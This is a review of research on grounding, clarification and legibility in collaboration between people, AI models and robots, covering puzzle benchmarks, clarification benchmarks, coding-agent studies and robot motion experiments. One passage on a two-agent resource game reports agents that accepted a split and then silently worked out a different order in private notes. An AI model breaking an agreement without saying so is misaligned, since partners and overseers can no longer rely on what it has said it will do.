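A view of the work can show whether a partner has understood what was said, which is part of grounding. It can also support situation awareness, which is a picture of the task and of what others are doing that is accurate enough to plan the next step. *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) illustrates the difference with a teacher looking over a student's shoulder. Situation awareness lets her see that the student has finished the first stage of a problem and that it is time to explain the second. The same view helps with grounding when she sees that the student has misunderstood her and that she has to rephrase what she said.

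To separate the two, the researchers first interfered with grounding. In an experiment with 32 pairs, they sometimes flipped and rotated the helper's views of the work area and the target in the same way. The helper could still compare the two views to see whether each piece was in the right place, but the helper's "left" no longer matched the worker's. Pairs took 86 seconds per puzzle with these views and 37 seconds with matching ones. With the altered views, pairs used fewer phrases such as "to the right of", and one helper resorted to "circle round back the other way". But they didn't comment on the state of the task, with remarks such as "ready for the next one?", any more often than with matching views, which suggests that they could still follow its progress.

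A later experiment varied how much of the work area the helper could see. The 24 pairs took 92 seconds when the helper had no view, 68 with a view the size of one puzzle piece, 59 with a view the size of four pieces, and 55 with the full view. With a smaller view, pairs talked more about the state of the task, but their use of spatial phrases did not change significantly. One helper asked the worker to "pan across" the puzzle so she could check it.

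Gergle and colleagues conclude that visual information supports grounding and awareness independently. The rotation experiment is the stronger evidence, because helpers could check every move, yet the work took more than twice as long when the partners could no longer use the same words for the same positions. The other experiment is less clear because a larger view helped more with tartan pieces than with plain-coloured ones, and awareness of progress should not depend on how hard the pieces are to describe. Gergle and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest view may also have made it harder to agree on where pieces should go.

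Developers can give an AI model a picture of the user's screen. The model may then see how far the work has got but still mean something different from the user by "the section above". A tester who scores only the finished work can't tell whether the model lacks the ability to track progress or to agree with the user on what words refer to.

### A puzzle benchmark for people and AI

Poelitz and colleagues adapted the puzzle to test pairs of one person and one AI model. The worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and must place four of them. The helper sees the target pattern but not the full set of pieces. After a practice puzzle, each pair solves four more. These all use the same four pieces in different arrangements, so a pair that realises this can ignore the other 20.

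The AI can be either the helper or the worker, and the helper may or may not have a view of the work. The "shared view" is a still picture sent with each of the worker's messages, which is less useful than a live view. In the rotation experiment, human pairs took 73 seconds when the worker had to send pictures and 50 seconds when the helper could watch live.

The benchmark measures three levels of the interaction, each with expectations drawn from studies of people.

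| Level | What the testers record | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the final arrangement exactly matches the target; number of words and turns | More matches with a shared view; more words without one; fewer errors and words as the pair gains experience |
| Communication | Whether each message presents a reference to a piece, asks for clarification, makes a repair or accepts what came before | More clarification requests and repairs without a shared view; fewer of both over time |
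| Reference | The noun phrases each partner uses for the pieces, their length, and whether they describe a piece or give its number | Partners develop shared, shorter names |

At the communication level, "place the red piece at the top" is a presentation, "which red piece?" is a request for clarification, "the one with three stripes" is a repair, and "Done. What is next?" is an acceptance. Poelitz and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label every message, so the counts depend on how reliably the model applies these labels.

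Poelitz and colleagues tested the benchmark on 40 people in the UK, each paired with GPT-4.1, and published the results in February 2026. Each person played one of two roles, with or without a shared view, so each of the four combinations had only ten people. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4.1, and they expect other models, prompts and interfaces to produce different results.

### Without a view, accuracy fell and talk did not increase

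Pairs of people and GPT-4.1 matched the target exactly more often with a shared view (χ² = 11.57, p < 0.001), but the number of words they used did not differ significantly with and without it (p = 0.65). In the earlier chat experiment, by contrast, people without a view made up for it by using more than twice as many words, and they still solved almost every puzzle.

GPT-4.1's style may be part of the reason. In the published dialogues, the model, as worker, announced its moves in full even when the helper could see the board. For example, it would say it had placed the cream piece with horizontal lines to the right of the spiral. It therefore had less to add when the helper could not see the board. Such reports are also weak evidence of understanding, because a worker that has picked up the wrong piece can still repeat the instruction's wording.

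Success did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition. This is stronger evidence against a large learning effect than a small one, because each condition had only 20 people and each puzzle was scored only as right or wrong. A pair that went from one correct piece to three would have shown no improvement on this measure.

Human helpers used fewer words as they went on, but only when they could see the work. When GPT-4.1 was the helper, its word count stayed about the same if it could see the work and fell if it couldn't. Poelitz and colleagues report this fall as significant at the 0.05 level, but their test result, F(1, 28) = 3.91, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, so the fall is less certain than they suggest.

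Communication departed most clearly from the expected pattern. Without a shared view, both human helpers and the AI workers they instructed asked for clarification and made repairs significantly less often than with one. Most of their messages accepted what the other had said. Human pairs would be expected to do the opposite, because they could only find out by talking whether something had gone wrong.

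Repairs decreased partly because a helper who cannot see a wrong piece cannot correct it, so fewer repairs do not necessarily mean less effort to understand each other. Human helpers also tended to give more exact instructions when they had no view, which would leave the worker with less to ask about. But these pairs made more mistakes, so the instructions cannot have been exact enough. Counting how often either partner questioned a wrong piece would be more informative. This should be possible with the data from Poelitz and colleagues, who logged the workers' moves as well as the messages.

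The comparison with people is also indirect, because the study included no human pairs. The expectations come largely from experiments in which people spoke to each other, had a live view and chose from fewer pieces. The chat experiment is the closest match, but it also used a live view and had only eight pieces. The benchmark still needs a run with two people typing to each other.

### Why people may have stopped asking

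In one dialogue without a shared view, GPT-4.1, the helper, told a person to place a beige piece in the top right corner. The person asked, "is that right?" The model replied, accurately, that it could not see the person's progress. It could have asked the person to describe the piece and say where it was, but it went straight on to the next piece without establishing whether the first instruction had worked.

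Poelitz and colleagues suggest that people ask questions at first and then give up because the model does not build on them. If so, people may ask for clarification less often because they are discouraged rather than because they understand more. Errors help to distinguish these explanations, as in the matching task. In the shared-view condition, people working with an AI helper asked fewer questions as the puzzles went on, but the helper's repairs did not decline steadily and the pairs did not become more accurate, which fits discouragement better than growing understanding.

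Poelitz and colleagues say their explanation is a conjecture. People may have expected little from an AI partner from the start. An earlier study they cite found that people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI rather than a person. Participants may also have wanted to finish quickly, since this was a paid online task with a five-minute limit per puzzle. An experimenter could test the explanation by having some AI helpers answer every question usefully and others ignore all questions, then comparing how often people ask again.

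Poelitz and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 failed to carry repairs forward. In their example, a person tells the model to place the cream piece with horizontal lines, then has to ask it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model places the same piece without rotating it, and the person has to ask again. A human partner might have remembered the rotation or asked about it. But the new puzzle had a different pattern, and the second instruction did not mention rotation either, so leaving the piece unrotated could be a reasonable default rather than a lapse of memory. The example would be stronger evidence if the pair had agreed that the piece should always be rotated.

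### Piece numbers and one-sided adaptation

GPT-4.1 largely did not adopt people's descriptions of the pieces. Most of the noun phrases in the conversations came only from the model, which kept using full descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person would say "the checkerboard". Most of the phrases people used also appeared in the model's messages. The number of shared phrases fell over time, but this alone does not show that the partners' language was diverging, because a pair that settles on one name for each piece also uses fewer phrases.

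Some people did adopt the model's habit of referring to pieces by number. When GPT-4.1 was the worker, it had to move each piece by writing a command with the piece's number and its coordinates on the board. The numbers then appeared in its messages, as in "the yellow checkerboard pattern piece (ID 10)". People could not see the numbers anywhere else, but some began writing instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". Some asked the model for a list of pieces and numbers, and others relied on memory. The use of numbers seemed to increase when there was no shared view, though not significantly.

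Poelitz and colleagues see this as a conceptual pact in which people adapted to the model, and there is a good case for calling it common ground. Their conversation established "ID 10" as a name both partners can use for the same piece. The name can be shared even though one partner introduced it, since in human pairs, too, one person often proposes a name and the other accepts it.

But the person did nearly all the adapting. A piece's number doesn't describe its appearance, so the person had to remember which number went with which piece or look it up. The model kept giving descriptions along with the numbers, so the person had no less to read. GPT-4.1 would also have understood the numbers from anyone, because its software required them, so its use of them is not evidence that it had adapted to this partner. The pair may have common ground about what each number refers to even though only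 one of them worked to establish it, and a single score for shared vocabulary would not show that imbalance.

A tester could record who introduced each shared term and who changed their wording to use it. The tester could also check whether the model adopts a name the person proposes. If someone calls the spiral "the snail", the model might use that name in the next puzzle or go back to "the light pink piece with the black spiral pattern".

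Numbering the pieces can also hide a misunderstanding. A human helper who can't see the board learns which piece is number 10 only from the model's description. If the model describes the piece wrongly, or the person matches the description to the wrong part of the target, both will use the number confidently while meaning different pieces. A shared view could expose the mistake as soon as the worker places the piece. Without a shared view, the tester would have to ask each partner separately to point to number 10.

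## Do AI systems notice and repair misunderstandings?

Partners who can't see each other's work have to find their misunderstandings by talking. Researchers label each turn of a conversation by what it contributes to understanding, so they can measure how often people and AI systems ask what an instruction meant or correct a wrong interpretation of it.

### How researchers code a conversation

Most of these labels derive from a 1992 scheme by David Traum and James Allen, which has seven grounding acts. A speaker can initiate a piece of information, continue it or cancel it, and a listener can acknowledge it. The partners can also repair it, request a repair or request an acknowledgement.

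In *Conversational Grounding*, Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues (2024) apply the scheme to pairs who compare two slightly different pictures over an audio call. In one exchange, a player mentions seeing only one stone, which introduces new information. The partner requests a repair by asking "Only one?" The player makes the repair by saying that it is one big stone, and the partner acknowledges this with "Okay yeah". The coders count the stone as common ground only after this acknowledgment. They also rate how firmly the pair has established it. The rating is high if the listener repeats the information back, medium if the listener says okay or uses the information, and low if the listener moves on.

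The two coders agreed well. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 for typed dialogues and 0.78 for spoken ones. Trouble in a conversation is harder to code. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025), two coders looked only at moments of friction in technical-support chats between people, and their kappa was 0.69 for requests for repair and 0.63 for repairs.

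Studies of AI systems mostly use a shorter list of acts, in which the difference between clarification requests and follow-up questions matters a great deal. People make a clarification request to find out what their partner meant, as when a student of English says she is the leader of her class and her teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" They ask a follow-up question when they take the meaning as understood and want to know more, as when a supporter hears that someone is changing jobs and asks whether they are happy about it. One test is to put "O.K." in front of the question. If it sounds awkward, the question is probably a clarification request, because people don't normally accept a remark and ask what it means at the same time. An assistant that has misunderstood a request can still ask plenty of follow-up questions about the wrong thing.

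### The first measurement of the gap

Both examples come from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), the first study to measure how often language models ask for clarification, ask follow-up questions and acknowledge what the other person said. The researchers took 100 human conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. Each time the supporter, teacher or fundraiser was about to speak, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then used GPT-4 to label the three acts in the human and model messages.

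GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. In the emotional-support conversations, 28% of the human supporters' messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 11% of GPT-3.5's. Clarification requests appeared in 3% of the supporters' messages and none of GPT-3.5's. But GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the English teachers did (11.6% and 12.0%).

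Shaikh and colleagues also checked whether the model acted at the same points as the person it replaced. Agreement was about 0.11 for follow-up questions and acknowledgements and almost zero for clarification requests. Agreement between two people given the same emotional-support conversations averaged about 0.375, so people don't fully agree on when to act either.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions made it ask too many. Follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of its messages, which was 1.5 times the human supporters' rate. The score for their timing improved from 0.12 to 0.26, but the few clarification requests it now made came at the wrong points.

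Part of the cause seems to be preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies that a rater has ranked. As a small Mistral model received more of this training, the timing of all three acts moved further from the human pattern. Questions were also more common in the rejected replies in the training data (18.4%) than in the preferred ones (13.8%). A rater who sees a single reply has little reason to reward a question whose benefit comes a turn later.

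### What chat logs show

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, examined logs of real use rather than having GPT-3.5 stand in for people in past conversations. The logs included 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which also ran on OpenAI models. The comparison set was 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns. Its labels matched human ones reasonably well overall, but the check included only seven clarifications, so small differences in that category are uncertain.

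| Measure | With an AI assistant | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User turns that repair or reword an earlier request | 23% | 7% |
| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| Follow-ups by users for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

These figures are the source of the study's best-known result, that models initiated clarification a third as often as humans and follow-up requests a sixteenth as often. The humans here were the models' own users. People who played the assistant clarified just as rarely as the models did, so the first ratio does not show that models ask for clarification less than a human assistant would. The follow-up ratio is better evidence of a difference between models and human assistants, because when both partners were human, they made follow-up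 requests at much closer rates.

Users of AI also did more of the repairing. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording something they had asked in an earlier session within the previous half hour. Many people evidently found it easier to start again than to fix the conversation. But Shaikh and colleagues warn that the three collections are difficult to compare directly because they contain different tasks.

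Misunderstandings were also more likely after earlier ones. In WildChat conversations, a user's first message had a 12% chance of signalling a misunderstanding. If the previous message had signalled one, the chance for the next was 30%. In Bing Chat the figures were 8% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, and one bad reply may well lead to another. But some requests are harder and some users are more particular, which would produce the same pattern even if no failure caused the next.

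### Predicting trouble and the Rifts benchmark

If some requests are likely to cause trouble whatever the reply, a system might recognise them in advance. Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read a user's message and predict, before the assistant replies, whether the user's next message will build on the reply, ask about it or try to correct it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this forecaster scored 0.61, and GPT-4o-mini with a few examples scored 0.51. The forecaster is weak across all requests, but it can pick out the clearest cases.

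Those cases became Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 real opening messages from WildChat, divided into four groups of roughly equal size. In the first, the message calls for open-ended joint work, such as preparing for a powerlifting meet a week away, and the model should ask a follow-up question. In the second, the request is badly underspecified, such as a piece of code with no instruction, and the model should ask for clarification. It should also ask for clarification in the third, where the question needs personal context, such as "What causes tailbone pain?" In the fourth, the model should answer without asking anything.

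| Model | Overall | Joint work | Badly underspecified | Context needed | No question needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 96.4% |
| o3-mini | 25.3% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 8.2% | 90.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 97.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 96.4% |

All five models scored below 33%, the score expected from random choice. A model that never asked anything would score 24% because of the group sizes, and these models did little better. The results date from early 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

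Adding a forecaster raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54%. The forecaster read each request first and, when it predicted trouble, added an instruction to ask a question. This shows that the model could ask when prompted and mainly lacked a signal for when to do so. However, the forecaster had an advantage because a similar one had chosen the test questions.

Rifts records whether a model asks a question, but not whether the question helps. A short list of causes followed by a question may help someone with tailbone pain more than a question alone. Rifts also bases its right answers on how users responded to the older OpenAI models in WildChat, and those users might have had nothing to correct if the replies had been better.

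### Requirements that emerge over many turns

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents use the many chances they have during hours of work to find out what a user wants. It took 75 tasks from three programming benchmarks that normally give the agent every requirement at the start. Instead, a simulated user, played by Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, opens with a vague request, then inspects the agent's files after each attempt and brings up further requirements and corrections. The benchmarks' original tests check the final code.

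They modelled the user on the most common type in a collection of real coding sessions, an expert who writes short messages and cares about exact details. In one task, the user asks for a way to send several streams of data over a single connection and approves the agent's plan. In later turns, the user corrects the settings, counters and function names.

| Model (June 2026) | All requirements at the start | Requirements revealed over turns |
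|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The two strongest models lost about half their score and took three to four times as many steps. With 150 runs per model in the interactive version, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the drop in score is clear for these two but not for Sonnet 4.6.

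Only part of the fall comes from misunderstanding. GPT-5.5 classified the causes of 287 failed runs, and about a third of its labels were for technical bugs. Another third were for requirements that the user had stated but the agent never implemented. Misinterpretations and bad assumptions were less common, at about 14%. Another 12% were for requirements that the simulated user never passed on, which is a fault in the test.

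The better models were good at working out what the user wanted. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were given the same brief request to improve how a library catalogue imports authors. GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100 for covering the hidden requirements, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19. By the end, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 each addressed more than 90% of the requirements on average, but one missing detail is enough to fail a task. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the user's first correction, before the user could mention anything else.

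Most of the fall appeared once the requirements came through a conversation, even without the user's difficult manner. With a plainer simulated user, who supplied the requirements when the agent asked, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks, though this user may also have left some requirements out. Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. *SWE-Together* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by basing both the tasks and the user's corrections on recorded sessions with real people.

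### Agreements that two agents fail to keep

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied a similar loss of shared understanding between two AI agents. The agents share a stock of resources, and each has private projects that earn points for a particular mixture, such as 50 points for three wood and two stone. Each agent can send up to five messages before both place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the stock of any resource, neither earns any points. Each game has four rounds.

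Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in all pairings. The researchers kept only scenarios that each model could solve alone on the first attempt when it saw both sets of projects, so the difficulty of the calculation could not explain a pair's failure.

In games where both agents could get their best result at once, pairs of identical models found the best joint split in 70% of rounds when they could talk, compared with 40% when they couldn't. Rates for individual pairings ranged from 44% for two copies of Qwen to 91% for Sonnet with GPT-5 mini. In the most competitive games, pairs of identical models found the best split in 33% of rounds when they could talk and 7.5% when they couldn't.

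The competitive games are weaker evidence about understanding, because the best joint split requires one agent to give up points for the other, and an agent might refuse even if it has understood. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated misunderstanding from self-interest. They also did not test pairs of people, so nobody knows how far below human performance these scores are.

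Qwen and GPT-5 mini still missed the best split half the time when they saw both sets of projects before talking, so lack of information was not the main obstacle. Seeing both sets made the pair less likely to order too much, but its rate of best splits went from 53% to 50%. The two agents also became more likely to settle on an early plan and stick to it when a better one was available.

Pairs of agents were much better at repairing failures they could see. After ordering too much, they repeated the same orders less than 1% of the time, and 83% of the rounds that followed earned points. After a round that earned fewer points than it could have, they repeated the same orders 29% of the time. The result of such a round doesn't show that anything went wrong, so the agents would have to ask about each other's projects to find out. Instead, they often accepted a proposal made in the first message,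 before either knew what the other needed.

Some pairs reached an agreement and then broke it. An AI judge found an abandoned agreement in 42% of the rounds where the agents ordered too much, although its labels agreed only moderately with human ones. In some of these rounds, an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the first agent then worked out a new order in its private notes without mentioning the deal. In Clark and Brennan's terms, these exchanges included both a presentation and an acceptance. A tester who coded only the conversation would have recorded successful grounding, so testers also need to check what the agents do afterward.

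### Training a model for later turns

If ordinary training favours replies that look good on their own, one remedy is to reward a reply for how the rest of the conversation goes. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. The value of a reply m is

MR(m) = E[R(h + m + f)]

where h is the conversation so far, f is a possible continuation, R is the score of the whole conversation and E is the average over possible continuations. To estimate it, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The score rewards success at the user's task and a lively exchange, and deducts points for length. Training then makes replies with higher values more likely.

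In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model assumes that the user also wants to remove punctuation and common words, and its final code is wrong. The trained model first asks which method the user prefers and how to handle errors, and its code passes every test. A reward based only on immediate success would give no credit for asking, because a question contains no code.

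The best-known version of the trained model reached 16.5% accuracy on mathematics problems and a 13% pass rate on coding problems, compared with 12.5% and 11% for the same base model prompted to ask questions. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance, which is a relative gain over low starting scores. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4% compared with the base model. However, everyone had to take at least eight turns, and people who can leave sooner may have less patience for questions.

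The trained model also asked more selectively. On a separate test of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, though it also asked unnecessarily on 28% of the clear ones. The base model asked on 16% and 10%, and GPT-4o on 15% and 4%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 7 points in the base model to 25 in the trained model.

### When is a question worth asking?

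Asking more questions is not always better. In the document study, one user of the model prompted to ask questions complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". People also took longer with that version than with the trained one. As the grounding criterion implies, how much a partner should ask depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, penalise both asking too much and asking too little. Each of their 300 programming and database tasks hides three to five gaps or contradictions that the agent discovers only as it works. Their score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

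Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, and scores 14.5%.

The four models tested in April 2026 could do most of the tasks when they had all the information, but they often failed to notice when something was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest Ask-F1 on the database tasks, at 57.5%. It solved 91% of them within three attempts when it had all the information, and 39% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%, largely because it asked about fewer than a quarter of the gaps in its information. On the programming tasks, all four models solved fewer than 10% when they had to ask.

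Ask-F1 still treats every gap as equally important. In HiL-Bench that is reasonable, because an agent can't pass a task without resolving all of them. In ordinary work, a wrong guess about a font matters less than a wrong guess about a bank account. A tester can allow for this by adding up the costs directly:

total cost = (number of questions × cost of a question) + (number of wrong guesses × cost of a wrong guess)

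Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests, of which 80 are clear and 20 are ambiguous. When it guesses what an ambiguous request means, it is wrong half the time. Asking a question takes a minute of the user's time and always resolves the ambiguity. One assistant never asks, and another asks about every request. A selective assistant asks about 15 of the ambiguous requests and, by mistake, 5 of the clear ones. It guesses at the other 5 ambiguous requests and gets 2.5 wrong on average.

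| Agent | Questions | Wrong guesses | Cost if a mistake takes 2 minutes to fix | Cost if it takes 10 minutes | Cost if it takes 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 10 | 20 minutes | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Always asks | 100 | 0 | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Selective | 20 | 2.5 | 25 minutes | 45 minutes | 270 minutes |

Each agent is the best choice at one of the three penalties, although its behaviour doesn't change. How often a model asks for clarification therefore isn't enough to determine which model is the better partner. A benchmark would need to report results for several penalties, or set the penalty for a mistake separately for each task.

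An agent can use the same reasoning to decide whether to ask. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model estimates how likely each possible meaning is, and how good its best action would be now and after each possible answer. The value of a question is the expected improvement, and the agent asks only if this exceeds the burden of asking. Suppose a guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, a mistake wastes 10 minutes, and asking takes one minute. A question that would settle the matter saves 2 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the chance of error is only 5%, the question saves half a minute on average, and the agent should act without asking.

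Dong and colleagues tested this rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Both exceptions came when the penalty for asking a question was high, so they may matter in practice. In a mixture of animal guessing and medical diagnosis, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 points with the rule and 3.65 with the best alternative at a moderate penalty per question. At four times that penalty, it scored −0.96 with the rule, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero. The rule depends on how accurately the model estimates its own uncertainty, and these estimates were less accurate for diagnosis than for animals.

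Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the circumstances. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats timing as part of the decision, since an answer is less useful once the agent has built on a wrong assumption than it would have been at the start. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person who supervises several tasks at once. A question about one task uses attention that another may need more, but an agent can sometimes look for the answer itself or do other work while it waits.

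## What makes an agent's intentions legible?

A person who can tell early what an agent is trying to do needs to ask less and can start their own part of the work sooner. Roboticists worked out how to measure this for robot arms, where the observer must infer the goal from movement alone. Their definitions also apply to software agents, although some of the underlying assumptions fit those agents less well.

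### Two inferences in opposite directions

People can predict someone's actions from her goal or infer her goal from her actions. If they know that a colleague wants coffee, they expect her to pour beans into the grinder, and if they see her pouring the beans, they conclude that she wants coffee. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) uses these inferences to separate two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

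Legibility and predictability conflict when an action could serve more than one goal. Suppose a robot reaches for one of two objects that stand close together. Anyone who knows the target expects a straight reach, but for much of the way a straight reach looks the same for both objects. If the hand swings outwards, away from the other object, an observer can tell sooner which object is the target, although the movement is less predictable.

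### How an observer weighs the goals

The fullest version of the theory comes from Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They assume that observers expect an agent to be efficient. A cost function C gives every path a number, and lower numbers mean more efficient paths. In their examples, C is half the squared speed added up over the whole movement, which is lowest for a steady straight line. The predictability of a path ξ is

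Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

so the cheapest path is the most predictable, and other paths become exponentially less expected as their cost rises.

To get from actions to goals, the observer applies Bayes' rule. A goal is more probable if it was likely from the start, and if someone pursuing it would probably have moved in this way. Adding up every possible path would be impractical, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sum with the cheapest one. If the agent started at S and has now reached Q, the probability of a goal G is

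P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) ÷ exp(−V_G(S))

Here V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest possible costs of getting to G from Q and from the start S, P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula compares the cost of reaching a goal via the observed path with the cost of going there directly.

Take two equally likely goals, each 10 cost units from the start, and two ways of heading for the first.

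| | Direct path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 5 | 6 |
| Lowest remaining cost to the true goal | 5 | 5.5 |
| Lowest remaining cost to the other goal | 7 | 9 |
| Total cost of reaching the true goal | 10 | 11.5 |
| Probability the observer gives the true goal | 0.88 | 0.97 |

On the direct path, the true goal gets a weight of exp(−5 − 5 + 10) = 1 and the other goal gets exp(−5 − 7 + 10) = 0.135, so the probability of the true goal is 1 ÷ 1.135 = 0.88. On the exaggerated path, the weights are 0.223 and 0.0067, which raises that probability to 0.97. The exaggerated path has a 15% higher cost, and someone who already knew the goal would consider the direct path about 4.5 times as likely as the exaggerated one.

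A legible path should make the goal clear early, so the legibility score averages this probability over the movement and gives more weight to the beginning:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the true goal, and f(t) can be the time remaining, T − t. Suppose a tester measures the probability the observer assigns to G* at three moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.88 and 0.98 on the direct path, that path scores (1.80 + 1.76 + 0.98) ÷ 6 = 0.76. If they are 0.80, 0.97 and 0.99 on the exaggerated path, it scores 0.89.

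### Where the model fits people, and where it fails

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the theory online with 432 people, who watched a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects. To measure predictability, they told people the goal, had them draw the path they expected, and then asked how well the actual path matched. To measure legibility, they asked people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. People correctly identified the goal sooner when the path had a higher legibility score, but the effect was small.

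The predictability scores worked for the dot but not for HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each described a different path. One thought its hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula requires the cost function the observer has in mind, and people who know little about a machine may have very different ones.

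The model also puts no limit on exaggeration. The effort spent so far is the same whichever goal the agent has, so it cancels out when the observer compares the goals. An agent can waste any amount of effort and still raise its score, as long as each detour increases its distance from the other goal more than its distance from its own. But if the detours get too large, real observers begin to wonder whether the agent is broken or going somewhere else.

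Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost of the path. To find a suitable cap, they showed 297 people seven versions of a movement, from the straight path to one with a cap of 320. Legibility stopped improving beyond a cap of 40. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the cap-320 version were less confident about the goal than those who saw the cap-40 version, and more often suspected that the robot was heading for neither object.

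### Does legible motion help people work?

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a robot, so they had to act on what it did rather than watch it on video. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person collected the ingredients that went with that colour. Each person worked with three kinds of motion. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, predictable motion took the efficient path, and legible motion exaggerated the direction of the cup.

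The main test was the third order, when the two remaining cups stood close together. People identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. People were by far the slowest with functional motion, partly because the researchers deliberately chose its least legible paths. On the first order, when the cups were far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well.

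Total task time did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = 0.27). Some people who had guessed the cup early looked back at the robot to make sure, which lost them part of the time they had gained. A small saving is still plausible, since 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion. Both the guess and the whole task need to be timed, because the clearest effect was on guess time, which alone would overstate the practical benefit.

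People rated the motion that was easier to coordinate with as more predictable, and their ratings of predictability and legibility were strongly correlated (r = 0.91). Some even called the direct path inefficient. Dragan and colleagues then showed videos to 16 other people, who didn't need to work out the goal. After imagining the motion they expected, these viewers chose the predictable motion as the closer match about 70% of the time. Questionnaire answers given after joint work may therefore reflect how easily the work went, even when the questions are about expectations.

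### Which intention should an agent show?

An agent has several intentions at once, and its partner may need to know only one of them. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) reports an experiment in which 45 people walked back and forth in a narrow hallway while a robot came towards them. One version of the robot made its destination legible. Others showed which side they would pass on, and two of these adapted to the person's movement.

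The robot that signalled its destination did worst. People changed speed more abruptly around it than around the robots that signalled a side, and they rated its competence at 4.6 out of 9, compared with about 5.7 for the two that adapted. In a hallway the destination was already obvious and the efficient path was already the most legible one, so signalling the destination gave people no new information. This robot also tended to keep to the middle, so the others may have done better partly because they moved out of people's way.

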